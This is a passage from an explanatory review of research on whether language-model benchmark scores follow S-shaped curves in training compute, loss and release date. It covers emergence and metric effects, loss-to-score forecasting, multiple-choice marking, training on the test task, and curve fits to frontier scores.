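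Such jumps worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. The left half of an S-curve also looks like a jump when the plot includes only a few models.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that marking rules hid some gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered the rules "at best an incomplete explanation", since scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. They also couldn't use the smooth loss to predict the scale at which a score would jump.

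Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the jumps mainly to the metric. They tested four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing marking, scores on the longer answers jumped. When they marked the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the models improved gradually with size. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K predicts.

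This is good evidence because the outputs were identical and only the scoring changed. However, the assumption that errors on different tokens are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. Four models are also too few to show how smooth the improvement is between sizes, especially since the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed published BIG-Bench results and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had listed appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics. A direct check on LaMDA is more persuasive. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under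 the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to how much probability the model assigned to the right option. The researchers also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them with a strict metric.

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think this work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while others persist. For example, models that differ only in their random training seed can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without. Such a split suggests that something in the models themselves has changed abruptly, although a strict marking rule might exaggerate the split.

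### Predicting loss first, then the score

If a score is a bent version of loss, a forecaster can predict the loss of a large model and then apply the bend. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed this two-step method for single tasks, building on one that Meta had used for Llama 3. They replaced general loss with a task loss, the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The first step predicts task loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, with a formula of the same form as the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The second converts the predicted loss L to a score:

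$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

Here k is negative, so the score falls towards the floor b as loss rises. All the S-shape is in this step.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The small models together took about 1% of the compute of the two targets. The larger target, with 13 billion parameters, used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. These were the predictions for it:

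| Benchmark | Predicted score | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The MMLU forecast is impressive at that distance. On the two ARC benchmarks, which are sets of school science questions, both steps made the forecast too low. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the second predicted too low a score for any given loss because the small models' results didn't show how steep the sigmoid would become.

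A result from the second step matters more for the measurement view. On each task, about 1,400 snapshots of the small models, taken during and at the end of training, lay close to a single sigmoid. A small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly scored about the same if they had the same task loss. The upper end of each sigmoid is less certain, because Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point, a perfect score at zero loss, to stabilise the fit. They also left out two tasks on which the small models' scores did not rise steadily.

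Later work has confirmed the link between loss and score when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of text to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. But the curve from loss to capability varies greatly between tasks and sometimes changes direction. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits a loss-to-score law to 14 common benchmarks, with low error on all of them.

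The link between loss and benchmark scores may not hold when the training data change. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares two series of models trained on the same sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. Existing open models with the same average loss also had different scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. One likely reason is that an average weights every token equally, although some tokens are more informative about the skill that a benchmark tests. The paper therefore gives each token's loss its own weight and passes the weighted sum through a sigmoid, which reduced the typical error to around 3 percentage points. The weights were chosen to make the sigmoid fit, so the predictions for larger models in the same families are better evidence than the close fit on the models used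 for tuning.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises both assumptions of the two-step method: that average loss is enough to predict scores on every task, and that the link between loss and score is logistic. It argues that such laws are too rigid and instead uses a neural network trained to predict a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores.

The most direct challenge to the method came from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted the score to training compute:

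$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the score adjusted so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times that much compute. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to the way a small error in predicted loss becomes a larger error in the score wherever the sigmoid is steep.

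Their correction applies more to the forecasting method than to the idea behind it. In the same data, a logistic function of loss or a similar measure accounted for over 95% of the variation in scores, so the second step, from loss to score, worked when the loss was known. A direct fit is also not always better. When Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one, predictions got worse on four of the eight tasks, in a test that extrapolated much further in compute.

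The Apple formula is the same as the all-or-nothing formula, with A standing for K × C₀^α. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it could bend into an S and fitted the data, not because they had derived it from marking rules. They write that its connection to mixtures of question difficulty "remains open". Smooth improvement measured by a strict metric would be expected to produce this curve, but a good fit cannot confirm that this is the cause.

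### Capability from many benchmarks

Loss is unavailable for most commercial models and hard to compare between models trained on different data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for the underlying quantity in the benchmark scores themselves. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the mathematics test GSM8K. The models came from 21 families, which are sets of similarly trained models in several sizes, such as Llama 2.

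They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

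For a model m in family f, with S_m as its values on these components, the method rests on two relations:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{score}_m) \approx \beta \cdot S_m + \alpha$$

In the first relation, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a different slope and starting point for each model family. The second relation is a sigmoid that converts capability into the score on a new task, and it is the same for every family. Within each family, the score therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the S comes entirely from the second relation.

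Within families, the first component did rise almost linearly, and a straight line explained over 90% of its variation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a family usually has only a handful of models, and a straight line also fits the middle of an S. There is also a tension in the equations, which treat the eight input benchmarks as linear in capability and only the new task as sigmoid. If every bounded score bends near its floor and ceiling, a weighted average of such scores does too, so the straight line can hold only over a middle range.

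The predictions are more convincing. Ruan and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of the other 30. They did this for four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: word unscrambling, Persian question-answering, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made prediction harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing GSM8K from the inputs.

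When Ruan and colleagues plotted scores against the combined capability measure, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth sigmoids. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast where scores would start rising sharply. Forecasts based on training compute were much worse, probably because the same amount of compute produces different capability in different model families. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

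The method also predicted how well models would work as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues held out the best 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores closely from the weaker models' scores. But the held-out group was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, so the predictions could have been close partly by chance.

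These forecasts show that benchmarks share a few underlying capabilities and that a sigmoid can link those capabilities to a new score. They are weaker evidence about the effect of compute, because the method predicts a score on one test largely from scores on others. Zhang and colleagues' data on post-trained models also support a general capability that grows with compute, but the finer components did not clearly rise with it.

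### Changing the questions and keeping the models

If the S-shape comes from how scores are measured, changing the mix of questions should change the curve even when the models stay the same. Removing the easy questions should delay the rise, and combining very easy questions with very hard ones should produce two climbs. The models' loss on ordinary text would not change. If the S-shape came from training itself, the same models' scores should follow a simple S on either mix.

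van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, came close to this test by making the same questions easier. In one method, they showed the model the opening part of a worked solution. In another, they showed the whole solution with a share of its words hidden. They could then vary the amount of help from none to a complete solution and record the score at each level.

They applied this to Delphi, a series of models with training compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and tested the models on GSM8K. Without help, scores stayed at the floor until 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. At each level of help, the scores followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, and more help moved the curve to the left. The curves rarely crossed. One formula described them all:

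$$\text{score} = \max\left(F,\; L + \frac{A - L}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and F, L and A set the floor and the limits of the curve. Since C and H appear in the same sum, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, this formula had an average error of 3.1 to 3.3 points for the two kinds of help. Fitting a separate curve to every model and every level of help reduced the error to 1.6 to 1.8 points, but required 42 to 102 parameters instead of six.

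The formula also predicted the unaided score of the largest model in each family from the smaller ones, with a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for a sigmoid fitted to the unaided scores alone. The small models had been improving all along, but the original test was too hard to show it. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Jones on systems that play board games, in which a larger board moved the curve of performance against compute without changing its sigmoid shape.

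This fits the measurement view well, though other explanations remain open. Someone who thinks models learn each skill along an S-curve would also expect them to learn easier skills sooner. Using a hint is also a skill, and Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even when given the entire worked solution. Near the floor, "capability" may not be a single quantity either. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, first by average score and then by whether they solved a question at least once in 50 attempts, and the two rankings had almost nothing in common.

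Hints also make all the questions easier together, which mostly moves the curve sideways. A sharper test would try to change the curve's shape by varying how question difficulties are distributed. Researchers could estimate the difficulties from one group of models, then pick three sets of questions with bell-shaped, even and two-cluster difficulties. They would plot the scores of a second group of models on each set against training compute. The measurement view predicts an S for the bell-shaped set, a nearly straight line with rounded ends for the even set, and a staircase for the two-cluster set. The two clusters would need to be far apart compared with the range over which a model goes from failing a single question to solving it. Otherwise the staircase would blur into an S, and researchers could not tell the two views apart.

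## The case that no single curve describes benchmark scores

Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores follow any simple curve in compute or loss, though people who attribute the S-shape to training or to marking agree that they do. These researchers find that on many tasks, scores jump around, stay flat or fall as models improve. A curve fitted to models trained on one kind of text also may not fit models trained on another.

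### What multiple-choice marking discards

Loss falls predictably with more compute, but scores on multiple-choice tests are much harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for where that predictability is lost. Three of them had written the 2023 paper that attributed emergent jumps to the choice of metric. The team ran five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the calculation that turns a probability into a score for each question.

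The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option, which is minus the model's loss on that option's text. Exponentiating it gives the probability that the model would write this option out of everything it could write. The grader then ignores everything except the listed options and calculates the correct one's share of what remains:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}} + \sum p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

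Finally, the option with the largest share counts as the model's answer, which earns one mark if correct and none otherwise. The wrong options first affect the calculation at the division, and from then on they can determine the mark.

Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest year, and the options are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The table gives invented probabilities for four models.

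| Training compute (FLOP) | Mercury (correct) | Venus | Mars | Jupiter | Mercury's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 10^21 | 10% | 22% | 5% | 3% | 25% | 0 |
| 10^22 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 1 |
| 10^23 | 40% | 44% | 3% | 1% | 45% | 0 |

The probability of the right answer, Mercury, doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. But Mercury's share of the total probability of the answer options goes down and up again, and the model's answer alternates between right and wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together in real models too. A likely reason is that a model learns that the answer must be a planet before it learns which one.

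The researchers measured the loss of predictability by calculating the rank correlation between compute and the result for each question across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the correlations, because it kept the models in the same order. After the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

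Part of the drop at the last step comes from the statistic. A mark can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot track compute perfectly. In a family of eight models, a question that only the largest one answers correctly has a rank correlation of 0.58 with compute, although nothing about it is irregular. This doesn't affect the drop from 90% to 40%, because the share is still continuous.

Averaging a benchmark score over hundreds of questions largely cancels random flips on single questions, but the average probability of the right answer still doesn't determine the average score. Suppose two models both give the right option 40% on every four-option question. The first spreads the other 60% evenly, so each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers every question correctly. The second puts the whole 60% on one wrong option and gets every question wrong, and a longer test would not narrow the gap.

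Forecasts based only on the right answer can still work. Bhagia and colleagues' small models lay close to a single sigmoid on each task, even though the measure of task loss ignored the wrong options. This could happen if models trained on the same text give similar probabilities to the same wrong options. There is less reason to expect it when the training text differs. The argument about wrong options therefore weakens forecasts that start from loss, especially for single questions, but it does not show that a benchmark's average score changes irregularly with compute.

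### Regular and irregular tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often scores on whole tasks improve regularly. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of different sizes on several collections of text. The horizontal axis was validation loss, a model's loss on text kept out of its training. A task counted as regular if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups:

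| Behaviour | What happens as loss falls | Could a rising S-curve describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse | No |
| Non-monotonic | Scores change direction | No |
| Noisy | Scores improve but scatter widely | Roughly, with large errors |
| Trendless | Scores show no clear direction | Only if all the models are on a flat part of the curve |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, then climb steeply | Yes |

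Lourie and colleagues found that a sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks better than a straight line. They still counted these tasks as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate. So some of the 61% of tasks they counted as irregular do fit an S-curve, and more than 39% of all tasks follow some simple rising curve. The counterexamples are the inverse and non-monotonic tasks.

Scores can fall when a model learns a misleading pattern before the right one. Suppose a test inserts the word "not" into familiar questions. A weak model guesses, while a stronger one may recognise the question, overlook the "not" and score below chance. An even stronger model may read the question properly, so scores fall and then recover. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites earlier work that found such U-shaped curves.

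Some irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both used. To put the two on the same scale, they measured the loss of 200 snapshots of Magnusson's models, which had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while Gadre's covered a wider range and did show one. A plot may therefore lack a trend only because the models are too alike, and a clean curve may depend on the particular way the questions were asked.

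The choice of text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between models. CoQA tests how well models answer questions in a conversation. When the researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, scored higher on CoQA at a given loss than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. The CoQA scores were the same both times, and only the models' positions on the loss axis changed. Plots against compute avoid this problem because they need no validation text.

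### Direct fits and broken power laws

Krajewski and colleagues wrote their study partly to answer such doubts. Their formula, -ln Q = A/C^α, predicts an adjusted score directly from training compute, and it was more accurate for larger models than the two-step method. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including programming, open-answer and multiple-choice questions. For the main comparison, every model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla made standard. Training compute ranged from 3 × 10^18 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a wide range for a controlled experiment, but Grok 4 used more than ten thousand times as much compute as the largest of these models.

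The study's design helps explain why its results were so regular. All the models in the main comparison had the same architecture and the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those scores varied too much. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that composite tests in the style of BIG-Bench can produce steps or reversals, and Gadre's 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench. The two studies are therefore compatible, since scores on popular benchmarks can rise smoothly under one training recipe once models are clearly above guessing, even if scores on a more varied set of tasks often do not.

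The Apple study did not test a logistic function of compute, so its success supports a smooth S-like curve without favouring the logistic.

A more flexible formula can also follow steps and reversals. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws end to end. With a single join, which they call a break, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

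Here y measures performance and x is compute or another measure of scale. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and y approaches a as a power law with exponent c₀, which changes to c₀ + c₁ when x is far above d. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. Each further break adds three constants, and with enough breaks the curve can fit any smooth function.

Caballero and colleagues tested predictions as well as fits. Against four rival formulas, the broken power law extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. Three of the rivals had no way to form an S on ordinary axes, so beating them says little about sigmoids. The fourth is more relevant:

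$$\frac{y - L}{(U - y)^k} = m\,x^q$$

L and U are the limits of y, and the other letters are fitted constants. When k is 1, the formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of x. It can therefore match any logistic curve, yet it extrapolated best on only 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. This counts against the logistic, although the image tests varied training data rather than compute, and all the models date from 2022 or earlier.

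Krajewski and colleagues later found that this flexibility can make predictions for larger models less accurate. They compared a broken power law with one break, which has six constants, with their own two-constant formula. On the models used for fitting, the broken power law had a typical error of 0.7 points, against 1.1 for the simpler formula. On the larger models, its average error was 2.0 points, against 1.5. The extra constants had probably fitted some of the noise.

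In a separate breakdown by benchmark, where both average errors were about half a point higher, each formula won on six of the twelve benchmarks. The table gives the three benchmarks on which each formula had its largest advantage:

| Benchmark | Error of the simpler formula (points) | Error of the broken power law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
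| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Neither formula is reliable for every benchmark, and a forecaster would not know in advance which to choose. Fitting a flexible formula also cannot reveal a sharp break far beyond the data. If f is 0.2, the bracketed term is 1.00001 at a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, which is too close to 1 for any real measurement to distinguish.

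### Training on data that resembles the test

Curves also move when developers change their training data. A developer who knows that a model will face multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems can train it on similar material, so that it practises the kind of question without seeing the actual test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

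They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They separated the models trained before November 2023 from those trained later, because developers began to describe such practices around that time. Their statistical model was

$$\text{score} = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c_e is the point on the log-compute axis where scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The equation describes scores that stay flat and then rise in a straight line, without leveling off at the top. It still accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, so these data give little reason to prefer a full S-curve.

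Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance level made double-digit improvements. The remaining difference between the generations was small and not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers used only older models and trained copies of them on the practice material. This produced a gap between the copies and the originals similar in size to the earlier gap between generations, and it disappeared when both groups received further practice.

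Another experiment suggests that much of newer models' advantage on MMLU comes from skill with its format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the grader compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. A gap appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options. Leaked questions would poorly explain this gap, because the content of the questions had not changed.

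Differences in training between generations of models can distort a curve drawn through both. If compute alone added 10 points on GSM8K for each tenfold increase, comparing an older model at 10^22 FLOP with a newer one at 10^23 would show a gain of 29 points, because the newer model also has the 19-point advantage of its generation. The smallest newer model in the study used 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the left end of the plot contained only older models. Combining the generations therefore makes the climb look steeper than it is for either one alone.

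As models trained more on the test task, their scores also began to rise at lower compute, and the apparent emergence of the ability gradually faded. On MMLU, training on the test task removes the flat start, while a more lenient scoring rule does not. This weakens the idea that the scoring rule alone explains the flat part of an S-curve.

Newer models can still be better even though the gap disappears. A model that learned mathematics from well-chosen training data can really do mathematics. Even after the adjustment, newer model families modestly improved the best score for a given amount of compute. The adjustment requires suitable practice material, which may be expensive or impossible to find for an unusual task.

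Plotting scores against loss instead of compute does not solve the problem. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and researchers at Meta, equal loss implies equal capability only when the training data are the same.

Krajewski and colleagues found that the shape of the curve can depend heavily on the training data. When they trained models on C4 alone, eight general benchmarks still followed their formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level. With a different mixture of text, scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose steadily over the same range of compute.

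### Smoother averages and upper boundaries

Defenders of a simple curve can argue that averaging removes much of the irregularity, but an average can also hide scores that move in opposite directions. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks, and Owen's forecasts were better for whole benchmarks than for single tasks. However, if scores on one task rise from 20% to 80% while scores on another fall from 60% to 40%, the average still rises from 40% to 60%. That curve may satisfy someone forecasting general progress, but a safety researcher who needs to know when models will acquire a particular dangerous ability cannot rely on it.

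Another reply is to compare only the best models at each level of compute, as Zhang and colleagues did with their upper boundaries. *Small-Scale Experiments* helps explain why this produces smoother curves. Before training, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of settings, kept the best results at each size and looked for a regular trend in loss. They could see no trend with 4 combinations per size and a rough one with 64, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

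Small models were also harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore adds the most scatter at the left end of a curve, where forecasters look for early signs of improvement. But this experiment measured loss, so it does not show how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become regular with better tuning.

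Random flips on single questions and scatter from poor tuning are weak arguments against an S-curve for a whole benchmark, because averaging and careful tuning greatly reduce them. Tasks with inverse or U-shaped score curves remain exceptions, even though a benchmark average hides them.

The objection about training data is the hardest to answer. Averaging over benchmarks will not cancel the effect if developers train for many of them at once, because the scores all move in the same direction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on five further benchmarks, including GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Upper boundaries also move, as Zhang and colleagues found on MATH Level 5. A curve that accurately describes one generation of models can therefore be 19 points too low for the next, as it would have been on GSM8K.

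## Do scores follow an S-curve over calendar time?

Forecasters often plot benchmark scores against release dates because developers publish those dates but seldom disclose how much compute they used to train their best models. Such a plot combines the effects of growth in compute with those of changes in training methods and data. The scores follow a logistic curve only if these together improve models at a steady pace.

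### From compute to dates

Suppose a benchmark's score is logistic in the logarithm of training compute C, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. The logit of the score is then a straight line, a + b log₁₀ C. If developers start from C₀ and multiply compute by a constant factor G every year, log₁₀ C equals log₁₀ C₀ + t log₁₀ G after t years. Substituting this gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) = (a + b\log_{10} C_0) + (b\log_{10} G)\,t$$

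Everything on the right side of the equation except t is constant, so the logit rises linearly with time and the score follows a logistic curve. When compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, plotting scores against time gives the same shape as plotting them against the logarithm of compute.

Better training methods fit into the same equation if they act like extra compute. Effective compute is the amount the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If actual compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. A benchmark that needs a 100-fold increase (two orders of magnitude) to go from 10% to 90% would then take 2/1.18, or about 1.7, years to do so.

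| Years from the midpoint | Effective compute, relative to the midpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| -1.7 | 1/100 | 1% |
| -0.85 | 1/10 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 10 | 90% |
| 1.7 | 100 | 99% |

With growth in compute alone, the same climb would take 2.9 years.

The calculation assumes that compute grows by the same factor every year and that methods improve at a constant rate. It also assumes that a new method only moves the curve sideways, without changing its slope or ceiling. If growth in effective compute dropped from 15-fold to fivefold a year when the score reached 50%, the score would take 0.85 years to rise from 10% to 50% and 1.4 years to rise from 50% to 90%. The plot would still look like an S, but its upper half would be stretched, and someone fitting a logistic curve might mistake the slower growth in effective compute for an approaching ceiling.

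The argument also works with capability in place of compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Their model assumes that scores are a sigmoid function of capability, so a constant rise at that rate would produce logistic curves over time. However, the estimate itself depends on that assumption.

### Dates and compute in one model

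Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the year and the compute inside the same sigmoid. They studied ImageNet, a benchmark on which a model has to name what a photograph shows, and wrote its accuracy P as a product of two logistic functions:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_3 \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_2(\text{year} - 2012) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{data})$$

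Here σ is the logistic function, and data is the number of training images. Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet, a model from 2012. Because the two terms multiply, plenty of compute cannot make up for too little data. Their estimates imply that a model with unlimited compute, trained on AlexNet's images with 2012 methods, would have reached about 86% accuracy.

The year terms represent better methods. The year term in the compute sigmoid was clearly positive, equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months). The one in the data sigmoid was too small to distinguish from zero. The central estimates give an accuracy of 61% for a model with AlexNet's compute and data in 2012, close to AlexNet's actual 63%, and a predicted 81% for a hypothetical model with the same compute and data in 2022.

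This example shows clearly how an S-curve in compute becomes an S-curve in time, but it is weak evidence that ImageNet scores followed such a curve. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed constant progress in methods because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and most of those models came from later years. They warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. The data also cover only the upper part of the curve. The compute sigmoid was already at 71% for AlexNet, and in that range a logistic function closely resembles a power law.

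Their estimates also cast doubt on the simple derivation's assumption that a year of better methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every score. They estimate that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80% and less than a month for 88%. Early methods could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so a small improvement in methods greatly reduced the compute needed. A single growth rate for effective compute may therefore work in the middle of a curve but fail near the top.

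### Curves fitted to record scores

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compiled the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For five benchmarks, he compared how well S-curves and straight lines over time fit the frontier envelope, the best score any model had reached by a given date.

The three candidates were a straight line, a logistic curve with four parameters, and a Gompertz curve. A Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that is steepest 37% of the way from floor to ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for all-or-nothing marking would produce this shape over time if compute grew by a constant factor each year.

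Krakauer chose between the curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a curve fits and adds two points for each adjustable parameter. A lower AIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as negligible.

| Benchmark | AIC, straight line | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | Fitted ceiling of the best curve | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
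| GPQA Diamond | 29.6 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 92% (logistic) | 8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.0 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 104% (Gompertz) | 10 |
| MMLU | 27.0 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 94% (logistic) | 7 |
| GSM8K | 43.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 | none (line) | 10 |
| MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 44.8 | none (line) | 9 |

Only GPQA Diamond clearly favours a sigmoid. On MMLU, the logistic curve beats the line by 1.1 points, which is too little to matter, although its fitted ceiling of 94% is close to the ceiling implied by Gema and colleagues' error count. On HumanEval, the Gompertz curve beats the line by slightly more but levels off at an impossible 104%. The line is slightly better on GSM8K and much better on MATH. The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3 points, so these data cannot show whether the S is symmetrical.

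On MATH, the line's AIC is 7.5 lower than the logistic curve's, which is a surprisingly large gap. A logistic curve with a low enough floor and a high enough ceiling is almost straight in the middle, so it should fit nearly as well as any line, and its two extra parameters should raise its AIC by only about 4. Limits on the ceiling during fitting could explain the larger gap. If so, MATH scores rose more evenly than a sigmoid with a realistic ceiling would allow. This linear rise could not have lasted long, since the line would soon pass 100%.

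Even the GPQA Diamond result is less certain than its AIC lead suggests, because eight points are too few to settle whether a four-parameter curve is justified. The AIC penalises extra parameters too little in small samples, and the standard correction adds 2k(k+1)/(n-k-1) for a curve with k parameters and n points. For eight points, this adds 13.3 to the logistic curve's AIC and 2.4 to the line's, which shrinks the logistic's lead from 12.9 to 2.0. Statisticians often count the amount of scatter as another parameter, which gives the line the lower corrected AIC.

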